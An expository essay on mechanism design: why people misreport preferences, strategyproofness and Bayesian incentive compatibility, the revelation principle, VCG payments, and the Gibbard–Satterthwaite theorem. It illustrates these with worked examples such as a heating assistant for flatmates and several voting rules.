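# Mechanism design for honest preference reports when people gain from misreporting

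## Why someone would misstate a preference, and what an honest mechanism is

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for collective decisions when participants know things the rule-maker does not, usually their own preferences. The rule-maker can ask, but someone who sees how their answer will affect the outcome may get a better result by answering falsely. The economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a system in which participants send messages and an announced rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. In 1972 he added the idea of incentive compatibility, which holds when participants have good reason to send honest messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey that accompanied the Nobel prize for Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, dates the theory's wide usefulness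 from that addition.

Software that acts on stated preferences has the same problem. Suppose an assistant controls the heating in a flat and has to set one temperature for three people. Ana wants 18 degrees, Ben 20 and Cara 25, and each is less content the further the temperature is from the one they want. The assistant asks each of them for a number between 15 and 30 and sets the average. If all three answer honestly, the flat is at 21. Cara can answer 30 instead, which raises the average to 22.7, closer to the 25 she wants. The others can also gain by misreporting. If the other two are honest, Ben can get exactly 20 degrees by answering 17, and Ana can bring the temperature down to 20 by answering 15.

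When all three do this at once, Ana answers 15, Cara answers 30 and Ben, to offset Cara, answers 15. The flat ends up at 20 degrees, and nobody can get a temperature they prefer by changing only their own answer. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (Hossain and Shah, 2020) cites an earlier proof that averaging over a limited range always has such an equilibrium and that it always leads to the same outcome. Without the limits, Cara could answer 37 and get her 25 degrees, Ana could respond with a number far below zero, and their answers would never settle.

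Misreporting does little harm in this flat. The sum of the squared distances between the temperature and the three ideals rises from 26 under honest answers to 29 in equilibrium. The harm can be much greater in bigger groups. Hossain and Shah proved that, in the worst case, the ratio of the equilibrium total to the honest total grows in proportion to the number of people, even if only one person misreports.

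### When a false answer pays

Cara would have no reason to exaggerate if she lived alone and the assistant served only her preferences and showed her answer to nobody. Answering "25" would then get her 25 degrees, and any other answer would get her a temperature she likes less. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) treats ordinary choice as a mechanism with one participant, who reports a ranking and receives the highest-ranked item available. Learning what the user wants may still be hard for such an assistant, which is the problem that assistance games model, but the user has good reason to help.

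When several people share one outcome, they may misstate their preferences, and whether they exaggerate or understate depends on who pays. The flatmates exaggerate because a stronger answer costs them nothing. If the assistant divided the heating bill according to how much each person claimed to care about warmth, they would understate their wishes. Paul Samuelson described this second pattern in 1954, when he argued that no system could supply public goods (things like clean air, which everyone enjoys together) at the right level, since each person gains by feigning indifference. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives everyday examples of the same problem, such as farmers sharing the cost of a drainage system and adult siblings sharing the care of their parents.

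Scarcity can also give people a reason to misreport, even when each receives something separate. The clothing retailer Zara predicts demand at each shop partly from figures the shops supply. When a popular item runs short, a manager who inflates the figure can hope for a larger share, and Hossain and Shah point to substantial evidence that such manipulation is widespread. Rationing places according to people's rankings can also reward misreporting. In *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, Li (2024) recounts that the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs used to tell applicants that it was in their interest to rank hospitals honestly, which was false under the algorithm it then used. Li thinks the claim was a genuine mistake, which suggests that it can be hard to tell whether a rule rewards honesty.

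People also have reason to misreport when someone else will use their answer to make a deal with them. In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) gives the example of a single object for sale. It is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with equal probability, and each knows only their own value. Both report their values to a mediator, who recommends a price halfway between the two whenever the buyer's is higher. A seller who values the object at $0 and reports this honestly gets $10 from the $20 buyer and $50 from the $100 buyer, an average of $30. If he claims it is worth $80 to him, he can't sell to the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer, an average of $45. So he lies, and when the buyer values the object at $20, they miss a sale that would have benefited both of them.

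### Two standards of honesty

We can use Cara's case to define exactly when a mechanism rewards honesty. Her private preferences are a function *v* that gives her value for each possible outcome. She reports a function *r* of the same kind, which may differ from *v*. Everyone else's reports are *s*, and the outcome rule *f* turns all the reports into an outcome, *f(r, s)*. If money changes hands, a payment rule *p* sets what she pays, *p(r, s)*, which is negative when she receives money. Her utility is her value for the outcome minus her payment. In the flat there are no payments, and her value falls with each degree between the temperature and 25.

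A mechanism is strategyproof if, for every participant and for every *v*, *r* and *s*,

*v(f(v, s)) − p(v, s) ≥ v(f(r, s)) − p(r, s).*

The left side is what she gets from an honest report, and the right side is what she gets from any other report. This means no one can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Economists also call this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility.

The weaker standard, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires the inequality to hold only on average. Write *S* for the others' honest reports, which Cara does not know, and *E* for the average over her beliefs about them. Then, for every participant and for every *v* and *r*,

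*E[v(f(v, S)) − p(v, S)] ≥ E[v(f(r, S)) − p(r, S)].*

Honesty is then best on average, provided that the others are honest too and that beliefs about them are correct.

Myerson's revised plan for the sale is Bayesian incentive compatible but not strategyproof. A seller at $0 and a buyer at $100 still trade at $50. If the seller is at $0 and the buyer at $20, they trade at $20, and if the seller is at $80 and the buyer at $100, they trade at $80, but in both cases the mediator lets the sale go ahead only five times in six. A seller at $0 now expects $33.33 whether he reports honestly or claims $80, so he gains nothing by lying. To remove the incentive to lie, the plan gives up a worthwhile sale one time in twelve. But if the seller overheard the buyer say "$100" before he reported, honesty would bring him $50 and claiming $80 would bring him an expected $66.67.

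Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, proved that a mechanism must be strategyproof if honesty is to be best under all possible beliefs. If a lie would help someone against a particular set of reports, a person who felt certain of facing those reports would tell it. People in a strategyproof mechanism therefore don't need to guess what others will report. Li notes that William Vickrey recommended his 1961 auction for this reason, since a bidder only has to work out what the item is worth to him.

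### The revelation principle

A designer need not ask for preferences. People might haggle, bid in rounds, or fill in a questionnaire on which everybody knows that everybody exaggerates, and the results might be good. Examining every such scheme would be hopeless, but the revelation principle makes it unnecessary. If people reach an outcome in equilibrium under any mechanism, they can also reach it by reporting honestly, in equilibrium, under a mechanism that simply asks for their preferences. Allan Gibbard formulated the earliest version in 1973, and several economists independently extended it over the following years.

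The proof starts with an equilibrium of any mechanism. In that equilibrium, a person with preferences *v* sends some message *m(v)*, and no other message would serve them better, given how the others behave. The proof then adds a proxy between the people and the mechanism. Each person tells the proxy their preferences, and the proxy sends the message that someone with those preferences would have sent in the equilibrium.

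If everyone is honest with the proxy, the old mechanism receives the same messages as before and produces the same outcome. If one person falsely claims to have preferences *r*, the proxy sends *m(r)*. That person could already have sent *m(r)* in the old mechanism and would have gained nothing, so the false claim gains nothing either. In Myerson's phrase, "nobody can gain by lying to himself". Dasgupta and colleagues proved the result for both standards. The new mechanism is strategyproof if each original message was best whatever the others did, and Bayesian incentive compatible if each was best on average given people's beliefs.

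A proxy for the flatmates would take the honest answers 18, 20 and 25, turn them into 15, 15 and 30, and set the heating to 20 degrees. Strictly, the proof does not cover this case, because Ben's 15 depends on his knowing what Ana and Cara want, whereas *m(v)* may depend only on a person's own preferences. Honesty is still best here, because Hossain and Shah show that the equilibrium outcome of averaging always matches the outcome of a strategyproof rule related to the median rule. For this flat, the rule picks the middle value among the three reports and the fixed numbers 15, 20, 25 and 30.

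All this assumes that the designer keeps to the rules. Myerson assumes a trustworthy mediator to whom each person reports separately and in confidence. The seller who admits that the object is worth nothing to him has to believe that the mediator will apply the announced plan and will not tell the buyer. Many designers cannot commit themselves in this way, and the revelation principle does not cover them.

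The proxy also needs information about how people would have behaved, which under the Bayesian standard includes their beliefs about each other. And honesty may not be the only equilibrium of the new mechanism. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a case in which the original mechanism always gives an acceptable outcome, but its honest counterpart has an additional equilibrium where people misreport and get an outcome that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. Their example requires people who are indifferent between some of the outcomes. The problem doesn't arise when everyone ranks the outcomes strictly and the mechanism is strategyproof.

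### The menu test

Checking the strategyproofness inequality for every *v*, *r* and *s* is laborious. In 1979 Peter Hammond published an equivalent condition that is much easier to picture. With the others' reports fixed, Cara's menu is the set of outcomes she could get by varying her own report, each with its price if there are payments. Her actual report cannot change the menu, which already includes the result of every report she could make. A mechanism is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always gets each person their favourite item from their menu.

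Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, prove in a few lines that a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when honesty always gets each participant the best item on her menu. Suppose the mechanism is strategyproof. Some report would get Cara each item on her menu, and honesty does at least as well as any report, so honesty gets her the best item there. Conversely, suppose honesty always gets her the best item on her menu. Any other report also gets her an item on the menu, so it cannot do better.

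Averaging is not strategyproof. With Ana at 18 and Ben at 20, Cara's menu runs from 17.7 degrees, if she answers 15, to 22.7, if she answers 30. She likes 22.7 best, but her honest answer gets her 21. Ben's menu runs from 19.3 to 24.3, which includes the 20 degrees he wants, but his honest answer also gets him 21. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) states that when people care only about the outcome's distance from their ideal, as they do here, an honest report under a strategyproof rule yields the point on the person's menu nearest to that ideal.

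A majority vote between Yes and No passes the test. If the other four members of a committee of five split evenly, the fifth member's menu contains both options, and voting for the preferred one secures it. Otherwise, the menu contains only one option and the fifth vote changes nothing. A queue in which people take turns picking from what is left also passes, because nobody can affect what those ahead of them have taken. When there are payments, the price of an outcome may depend on other people's reports but never on one's own. Otherwise, people could gain by misreporting to get the same outcome at a lower price.

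A strategyproof mechanism can still be a poor one. Under a dictatorship, which always follows one fixed person's report, that person's menu contains every outcome and everyone else's contains only one, so no one gains by lying. The size of the menus therefore matters too. Basteck and Lojkine proved that, as long as any outcome could be a person's favourite, the only way to improve a strategyproof mechanism for some people without hurting others, while keeping it strategyproof, is to add options to menus and remove none.

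### False reports without a motive

The definitions assume that people know what they want. Cara might answer 30 because she expects to enjoy 30 degrees, then discover when the flat reaches 25 that she is warm enough. Her answer was an honest mistake rather than a misreport, because a misreport differs from what the person believes they prefer. The assistant receives 30 in either case, and if it averages the answers, the mistake and the misreport do the same harm.

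Francis Galton disliked averages for a related reason. In 1907 he reported on a competition in which about 800 people at a country fair guessed the weight of an ox. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, observe that a few wild guesses, of zero or a million pounds, would have left the middle guess unchanged but could have moved the average. Galton's complaint, quoted in *Statistical Investigations*, was that averaging gives cranks a voting power "in proportion to their crankiness". Cranks are sincere, though, and a strategyproof mechanism removes the gain from deliberate misreports without correcting sincere mistakes.

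People can also know their preferences but misunderstand the mechanism. Li describes applicants to degree programmes in Israel and Hungary who ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one, even though the procedure was strategyproof and they could gain nothing by misreporting. It is hard to think of a preference that would explain this ranking. Gonczarowski and colleagues avoid the word "truthtelling" because a person who departs from the best strategy may not intend to deceive anyone.

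## 1961–1979: payments that make the honest report the best one

The flatmates in the heating example exaggerated because a stronger answer cost them nothing. Between 1961 and 1979, economists worked out how to charge people for their answers so that answering honestly is always best for them. They began with the sale of a single object.

### The second-price auction

In an ordinary sealed-bid sale, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Someone who bids their full value gains nothing by winning, so everyone bids less, and how much less depends on what they expect from the others. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey worked out the equilibrium for a simple case in which each bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With *N* bidders, each bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of their value, or half with two bidders and nine tenths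 with ten. The object still goes to the person who values it most. But if the bidders' values come from different ranges, they lower their bids by different proportions, and someone who values the object less may win.

Vickrey proposed that the highest bidder should still win but pay only the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth 10 to one bidder. If the highest other bid is 8, a bid of 10 wins the object for 8, a gain of 2. Any other bid above 8 gives the same result, and a bid below 8 loses the object and the gain. If the highest other bid is 13, a bid of 10 loses and the bidder pays nothing. Only a bid above 13 would win, and the bidder would then pay 13 for an object worth 10. So a bid other than the true value never does better and sometimes does worse, though bidders in experiments do not always see this. The other bids set the price, and an honest bid always gets the bidder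 the better of two options, the object at that price or nothing at no charge.

The seller collects the second-highest bid instead of the highest, but bidders no longer have a reason to bid low. In Vickrey's simple case, both auctions bring in the same price on average, one third with two bidders. When bidders' values come from different ranges, either auction may bring in more. If the winner paid the third-highest bid, people would gain by bidding above their value. They would sometimes beat a rival who had bid more than the object was worth to them, and still pay less than it was worth because the third-highest bid was lower.

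Vickrey assumed that bidders do not collude, and later work on collusion and false names showed how much his rule depends on that assumption. Sellers had tried the rule before he analysed it. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces it to nineteenth-century stamp sales.

### Charging people for what others lose

If the winner of a second-price auction had stayed away, the runner-up would have won the object. The price therefore equals the value the other bidders lose because the winner took part. Such a charge can work for almost any group decision. Clarke applied it to shared goods in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971), and Groves applied it to the divisions of a company in *Incentives in Teams* (1973). Neither knew of the other's work or of Vickrey's. The general rule is to choose the outcome with the highest total reported value and charge each person the value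 the others lose because of that person's report. Economists call this charge a VCG payment, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. Since 2024, some researchers have proposed using it in training language models.

Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, explain the rule with two options, A and B, and three voters, here called Ana, Ben and Cy. Ana values A at 60 more than B, while Ben and Cy value B at 40 and 30 more than A. If all three report honestly, B wins by 70 to 60.

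Without Ben's report, A would have won by 60 to 30. His report makes Ana lose 60 and Cy gain 30, so Ben pays their combined loss of 30. Without Cy's report, A would have won by 60 to 40, so Cy pays 20. B would have won without Ana's report, so she pays nothing. Ben and Cy each end up 10 better off than if A had won.

Ana can't gain by exaggerating. To make A win, she would have to claim more than 70. Ben and Cy would then lose 70, so she would pay 70 for something worth 60 to her. A smaller exaggeration would leave B the winner. Ben can't gain by misreporting either. He pays 30 whether he claims 31 or 400, and if he claims less than 30, A wins and he loses his gain of 10.

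To prove that this works in general, take one participant whose true values are *v* and whose reported values are *r*. Let *O(x)* be the total value that everyone else reports for an outcome *x*, and let *M* be the highest total that any outcome would give them. The mechanism chooses the outcome *y* for which *r(y) + O(y)* is highest, and the participant pays

*p = M − O(y).*

This gives the participant a utility of

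*v(y) − p = v(y) + O(y) − M.*

*M* depends only on the others' reports, so the participant cannot change it. A report can affect only the choice of *y*, and the participant wants the *y* with the highest *v(y) + O(y)*. The mechanism chooses the *y* with the highest *r(y) + O(y)*. If the participant reports *r = v*, the mechanism chooses the *y* the participant wants, so no other report can do better. This holds whatever the others report, so the mechanism is strategyproof. If everyone is honest, the outcome is also efficient. Ausubel and Milgrom (2006), in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give essentially this proof for auctions of several items.

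The proof still works if the designer replaces *M* with any other amount that does not depend on the participant's own report. Economists call this wider class Groves payments. If the designer replaces *M* with zero, each person receives the total that the others report for the winning option. Ana would receive 70, Ben 30 and Cy 40, so someone would have to provide 140 to settle a choice worth 70 to the three of them combined. With *M* in the formula, the mechanism never pays anyone, and people whose reports don't change the outcome pay nothing.

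Groves had in mind a company whose head divides a scarce resource among divisions. Each manager knows things about their own division that the head does not, and may gain by sending false information. Under Groves's scheme, each division keeps its own profit and also receives what the head expects the other divisions to earn, given all the messages, minus a constant. Each manager then does best when the whole company does best, and the head does not need to check whether the messages are true. Ordinary profit-sharing has a similar effect, but it makes every manager suffer when a colleague runs a division badly. Groves's scheme protects managers from their colleagues' later decisions, although a colleague's false message can still hurt them. His proof assumes that the other managers are honest and decide well. The example of Ana, Ben and Cy does not need that assumption, because they only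 report values and make no further decisions.

### Whether any other payments would work

In *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (1977), Laffont and Green proved that if people may have any values at all, Groves payments are the only ones that make honesty a dominant strategy and always lead to an efficient outcome. In 1979 Bengt Holmström showed that the result also holds for narrower sets of possible values, as long as one can move smoothly between any two points in the set without leaving it. Ausubel and Milgrom prove a version in which a bidder may also value everything at zero and losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything, so the only possible payments are VCG payments.

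Ben's case shows why. Suppose B could be worth more to him than A by any amount from zero up, and he pays nothing if A wins. Given what Ana and Cy report, an efficient mechanism must choose A when this amount is below 30 and B when it is above 30. By the menu test, the price of B cannot depend on his report. At a price of 25, he would claim more than 30 to get B if it were worth 28 to him. At a price of 35, he would claim less than 30 to avoid paying if B were worth 32. Only a price of 30 keeps him honest in every case. But if B could be worth only 0 or 40 to him, any price from 0 to 40 would keep him honest, which is why the theorem requires a continuous range of values.

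Also in 1979, Kevin Roberts proved that payments can support very few goals other than efficiency if there are at least three possible outcomes and people may value them in any way. A strategyproof mechanism must then choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum of reported values, plus any fixed bonus for that outcome. The designer sets the weights and bonuses in advance. No payments can make honesty always best if the designer wants, for instance, to choose the outcome that leaves the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible.

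Without either one of Roberts's conditions, other rules can be strategyproof. With only two outcomes, a majority vote is strategyproof even though it ignores how much people care. In an auction, bidders usually care only about what they themselves receive, which rules out many patterns of values. A seller could then compare the square of one bidder's bid with the plain bid of another and charge the winner the lowest bid that would still have won, and neither bidder would gain by lying.

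### What to do with the money

Ben and Cy pay 50 between them. Dividing this equally among the three voters, at 16.67 each, would give them new reasons to lie. If Ana claimed 69 instead of 60, B would still win, but Ben would pay 39 and Cy 29, and Ana's share would rise to 22.67. Ben could gain by claiming 31 instead of 40, because Cy's payment would rise from 20 to 29 and Ben would get a third of the increase. If Ana and Ben both did this, A would win by 69 to 61, although B is worth more to the group.

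Tideman and Tullock conclude that the group must waste the surplus or give it to people who have no vote. They also suggest that two communities could swap their surpluses. Clarke mentions that the government could instead pay out the expected surplus before anyone reports, so that no report can affect anyone's share. Any error in the forecast would then leave a surplus or a shortfall.

In markets with both buyers and sellers, VCG payments usually run a deficit. Suppose that in Myerson's sale from the previous section, the seller values the object at $80 and the buyer values it at $100. The buyer pays $80, which is what the seller gives up, and the seller receives $100, which is what the buyer gains. Someone else has to supply the missing $20. Vickrey found the same shortfall in 1961 when he considered a public agency that would buy from all sellers and sell to all buyers. Every change he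 tried that reduced the cost either required outside information about the right price or gave traders a reason to misreport again. He doubted that the full scheme could ever be worth its cost.

Clarke's mechanism for public goods avoids a deficit by assigning each person a share of the cost in advance. Suppose a street lamp costs 90 and three neighbours each have a share of 30. The lamp is worth 80 to the first, 10 to the second and 5 to the third, a total of 95, so they build it. The second and third neighbours each pay their 30. The lamp would not be built without the first neighbour's report, and building it leaves the other two worse off by 20 and 25, so the first neighbour pays an extra 45 on top of the 30. The three payments total 135, which is 45 more than the lamp costs.

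If the lamp were worth only 70 to the first neighbour, the total would be 85 and they would not build it. The second neighbour would still owe 15 and the third 20, because they would have built it if either of those two had accepted their share of the cost. Fryxell, in *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, objects that nobody should pay when nothing is produced, and proposes a variant that is also strategyproof and efficient. Its payments come closer to matching costs as the population grows.

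Defenders of the original mechanism reply that the surplus is tiny in any large group. Clarke calculated that it is at most 0.05 per cent of the cost when there are more than ten people and each person's assigned price typically differs by 10 per cent from the price implied by everyone else's reports. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if all Americans voted on the annual federal budget in this way, the extra charges would total about $2,000, or a thousandth of a penny each. They would waste the money and treat it as a decision-making cost, which economists normally ignore.

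This is a good answer for a national budget but not for three neighbours, whose surplus was half the price of the lamp. The charges are small in a large group because one person's report hardly ever changes the result, but that also gives people little reason to work out what they want. Tideman and Tullock accept that voters would have almost no incentive to vote. Those who did vote would still do best by reporting honestly, but they might not have thought much about their answers.

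### Values measured in money

The mechanism compares Ana's 60 with the sum of Ben's 40 and Cy's 30 as if a unit of money meant the same to all three. If Ana is poor, 60 may be a large sacrifice for her, while Ben and Cy may be rich and barely notice what they pay. The outcome is efficient in that it maximises total value in money, but B could win even when A matters far more to Ana than B does to Ben and Cy.

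Roberts's theorem allows a partial remedy, because the weights can be unequal. If the designer counted Ana's report double, A would win by 120 to 70, and she would pay 35, half of what Ben and Cy lose. Honest reporting would still be best for all three. But the designer would have to know that Ana was poor without relying on her word, since anyone would claim poverty to get a double weight.

Tideman and Tullock take the distribution of wealth as given. They consider the worry that a group could use the mechanism to take things from individuals, for example by voting to replace someone's house with a park. They answer that majority rule has the same defect and that a constitution could limit which proposals people may vote on, perhaps by requiring compensation. Such limits would protect the homeowner, but they would not give poorer voters more influence over ordinary decisions.

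Wealth also complicates the proof, which assumes that a person's utility is the value of the outcome minus the payment, so that paying for one thing doesn't change what another is worth to them. Tideman and Tullock describe a voter who would pay $22 to have B instead of C and $32 to have A instead of B. He would pay only $50 to have A instead of C, not the $54 total, because he would feel poorer after spending the first $22. He can't express this if he has to give each option a single number. They let him report the closest numbers he can, since asking about every pair of options separately could produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

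A strict budget can leave a bidder with no strategy that is best whatever the others bid. Ausubel and Milgrom give the example of a company that values one radio licence at $1 billion and two at $2 billion but cannot bid more than $1.2 billion. One rival bids $800 million for a single licence. A second rival bids either nothing or $1.1 billion, and the company does not know which. If the second rival bids nothing, the company should bid less than $400 million for a single licence, so that its bid for the pair wins. If the second rival bids $1.1 billion, the company should bid more than $800 million for a single licence, so that it gets at least one. No bid is best in both cases, even though the company would owe only $800 million in either.

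### Why sellers rarely use VCG auctions

When several items are for sale, bidders may want particular combinations, and in a VCG auction they have to value every possible combination. Twenty items make more than a million combinations. Ausubel and Milgrom think this burden only partly explains why sellers rarely use VCG auctions. Other auctions that accept bids on combinations have worked in practice, including those for school milk in Chile and bus routes in London.

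They think low revenue matters more. Suppose a government is selling two radio licences. The first bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair but nothing for just one. The second and third bidders want one licence each and would each pay $2 billion for it. The efficient outcome is for the second and third bidders to get one licence each. Without the second bidder, the other two could have got at most $2 billion in value between them, which is what they get anyway, so the second bidder pays nothing. The third pays nothing for the same reason. The government therefore earns nothing from the sale, though it would have made $2 billion if either winner had stayed away.

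The payments can also look unfair. In another of their examples, two bidders each bid 12 for one of two identical items, but the first bids 13 for the pair and the second bids 20. Each gets one item and pays the extra amount the other bid for a second item, so the first bidder pays 8 and the second pays 1.

There is a partial defence of VCG auctions, much of it from Ausubel and Milgrom themselves. In their example, the government earns nothing because the first bidder has no use for a single licence. If that bidder valued either licence alone at $1 billion, the other two bidders would pay $1 billion each. More generally, revenue cannot fall this low when the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a rise in the price of one item never reduces demand for another. And if bidders' values are independent, VCG auctions raise at least as much on average as any other auction that always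 reaches an efficient outcome and in which losers neither pay nor receive anything.

That defence is weakest when some items are worth more together than apart, which is also when bids on combinations are most useful. Ausubel and Milgrom therefore regard the VCG design as a "lovely and elegant reference point" for theory and recommend other auctions in practice. Ausubel designed a rising-price auction that reaches the same result as VCG for identical items, provided each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. Bidders never have to reveal what they would have paid above the final price. VCG auctions are generally little used, but online advertising has been an exception, and by 2014 Facebook was selling its advertisements through one.

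## 1973–1989: proofs that general rules without payments can be manipulated

Three people have to choose one of four options, A, B, C or D, without payments. They use the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule in which each person ranks the options and gives 3 points to the first, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last. Two of them rank the options A, B, C, D. The third ranks them B, A, C, D. If all three report honestly, A wins with 8 points to B's 7.

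The third voter can do better by reporting B, C, D, A. Her honest report already gives B as many points as she can, but moving A from second place to last lowers A's score by 2 points, so B wins by 7 to 6. Her menu contains both A and B, and reporting honestly gets her A, which she likes less.

Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that, under almost every rule without payments, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

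### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem applies to rules that take a ranking from each person and choose a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may rank the options in any order, every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship. Under any other rule, someone can gain by misreporting for at least one set of rankings.

*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) lists every rule that nobody can manipulate. Under such a rule, either one fixed person chooses from a fixed set of options, or only two options can ever win and moving one of them up in somebody's ranking never makes it lose, as in a majority vote between two options. The theorem does not cover the rule for the shared flat, because the flatmates cannot have just any ranking of temperatures. Economists later found other limited kinds of choice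 that it does not cover.

Asking people how strongly they feel does not get around the theorem, because a strategyproof rule can respond only to rankings. If Ana reports stronger feelings but keeps the same ranking, her favourite item on her menu stays the same, and under such a rule so does the outcome. By the revelation principle, the theorem also covers haggling, voting in rounds and any other procedure in which everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Researchers have since applied the theorem to assistants that learn from people's actions when those actions require some sacrifice, and to language models trained on the feedback of people who disagree.

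*A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) uses an equivalent condition that helps explain why so few rules are strategyproof. When every option can win, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it has two properties. An option that everyone ranks first must win, and a winning option must keep winning as long as nobody moves another option above it. The Borda count lacks the second property. When the third voter reports B, C, D, A, B wins. If she changes her report to B, A, C, D, she still ranks B first, but B loses. Under a strategyproof rule, rearranging the options below the winner cannot change the result, but most voting rules use the order of those options to find a compromise.

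### A proof for two voters

The menu test gives a short proof for two voters, Ana and Ben, and three or more options. The proof assumes that every option can win and that the rule is strategyproof, so each voter always gets the best item on their menu.

If both voters put the same option first, it wins. To see this, take any option X and any pair of reports that makes it win. If Ana changes her report to put X first, X is still on her menu, so she gets it. If Ben then puts X first too, he gets it for the same reason.

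Now suppose Ana puts X first. Ben's menu contains X, because he can get it by putting it first as well. His menu must contain either nothing else or every option. Suppose instead that it contained Y but not Z. Ben could then make two different reports, with any further options at the bottom:

- If Ben reports Z, Y, X, he gets Y. Ana put X first and did not get it, so X is not on her menu. Z is on her menu, because she could get it by putting it first as Ben does. If she changed her report to X, Z, Y, she would therefore get Z.
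- If Ben reports Z, X, Y, he gets X. X is therefore on Ana's menu, and she would still get it if she changed her report to X, Z, Y.

So when Ana reports X > Z > Y, Ben gets Z by reporting Z > Y > X but X by reporting Z > X > Y. If his true ranking is Z > X > Y, he gains by lying, so the rule is not strategyproof.

The same argument with the names exchanged shows that Ana's menu contains either Ben's first choice alone or every option. Suppose that one of Ana's reports, with X first, leaves Ben with only X. Whenever Ben puts something other than X first, Ana can still get X with that report. Her menu then includes an option that isn't Ben's first choice, so it must contain every option, and she gets whatever option she puts first.

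Suppose Ana submits any report with W first, and Ben ranks first some option other than W and X. Ana gets W, so Ben's menu lacks his first choice and must contain W alone. This is true of every report Ana could make, so she is a dictator. If none of Ana's reports leaves Ben with only one option, his menu always contains everything and he is the dictator. With just two options, the argument that Ana is a dictator fails because Ben has no third option to put first.

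*Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) extends a two-person result to larger groups. It shows that two of the people can still bring about at least three outcomes between them for some fixed set of reports from everyone else. One of those two must be a dictator over the pair, and that person also controls the whole rule.

### Rules that use chance

The Borda count becomes strategyproof if a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance proportional to its score. With honest reports, A wins 8 times in 18, B 7 times and C 3 times. If the third voter moves A to last place, B's chance stays the same and A's falls, with the difference going to C and D, which she likes less than A. Lying therefore makes her worse off. But under honest reports C wins one time in six, although all three voters prefer both A and B to it.

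In 1977 Gibbard characterized all strategyproof rules that use chance. Such a rule is strategyproof if no one can raise their expected value by reporting a false ranking, whatever values lie behind their true ranking. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) gives his result for three or more options and strict rankings. Every strategyproof rule is a lottery over simpler strategyproof rules, each of which either depends on only one person's report or can choose between only two options. The Borda lottery uses only one-person rules, since it is equivalent to drawing a voter and taking their first choice with probability 1/2, their second with probability 1/3 and their third with probability 1/6. Drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them uses only two-option rules. In 1978 Gibbard extended the analysis to procedures in which people do more than submit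 a ranking.

If an option that everyone ranks first must always win, the only rules that remain are random dictatorships, which draw one person by lot and pick that person's first choice. In the Borda example, A would win two times in three and B one time in three. The third voter could not gain by misreporting, because her report matters only if she is drawn, and then she gets whatever she ranks first. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends the result to rules that may select a set of options instead of a single one.

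Random dictatorship treats people equally if everyone has the same chance of being drawn, and a minority of 30 per cent gets its way 30 per cent of the time. Its main drawback is that it ignores everything below people's first choices. Suppose three people each have a different favourite, worth 10 to them and nothing to the other two, and a fourth option is worth 9 to each of them. The fourth option would give them 27 in total, but random dictatorship always chooses one of the favourites, which gives them 10. The draw can also pick the one person in a thousand who wants something terrible, which may be tolerable when a group is choosing lunch but not when it can't undo the decision.

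Ties also cause difficulty, because the person drawn may have several favourites. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) shows that no extension of the rule to rankings with ties is both efficient and strategyproof.

More strategyproof rules are possible if the designer doesn't require that an option everyone ranks first must win. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* finds that the best strategyproof rules for favouring options many people rank first are lotteries over dictators, while the best for avoiding options many people rank last are lotteries over majority votes between two options.

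### What a lie requires and what it is worth

The theorem proves only that a profitable lie exists for some set of rankings. It doesn't show how often such rankings occur, how much the liar has to know, or how much harm the lie does.

The third voter in the Borda example needed to know how the others would vote. If they had reported A, C, B, D and C, A, B, D, her honest ranking would have made A win by 7 points to C's 6, while her lie would have elected C, her third choice, with 7 points to A's 5. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work showing that under many rules a voter cannot be sure a lie is safe without knowing a large share of the other votes.

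They also propose measuring the power a lie gives a voter by the number of extra copies of that voter's honest vote needed, in the worst case, to guarantee them a result at least as good as their best lie would. In the Borda example the number is two. One extra copy of the third voter's honest vote ties A and B at 10 points, and a second makes B win by 13 to 12. Under the Borda count, a lie is worth at most the number of options minus two in extra votes, however many people vote.

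Under plurality voting, where people name one option and the most popular wins, a lie can help a voter as much as adding honest votes equal to about half the electorate. Suppose 50 people vote for X and 50 for Y, ties go to X, and one last voter prefers Z to Y and Y to X. She can make Y win by voting for it. If she votes honestly for Z, 50 additional voters must also choose Z to give her a result she likes at least as much. Under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, the number of additional voters needed can be one less than the original number of voters.

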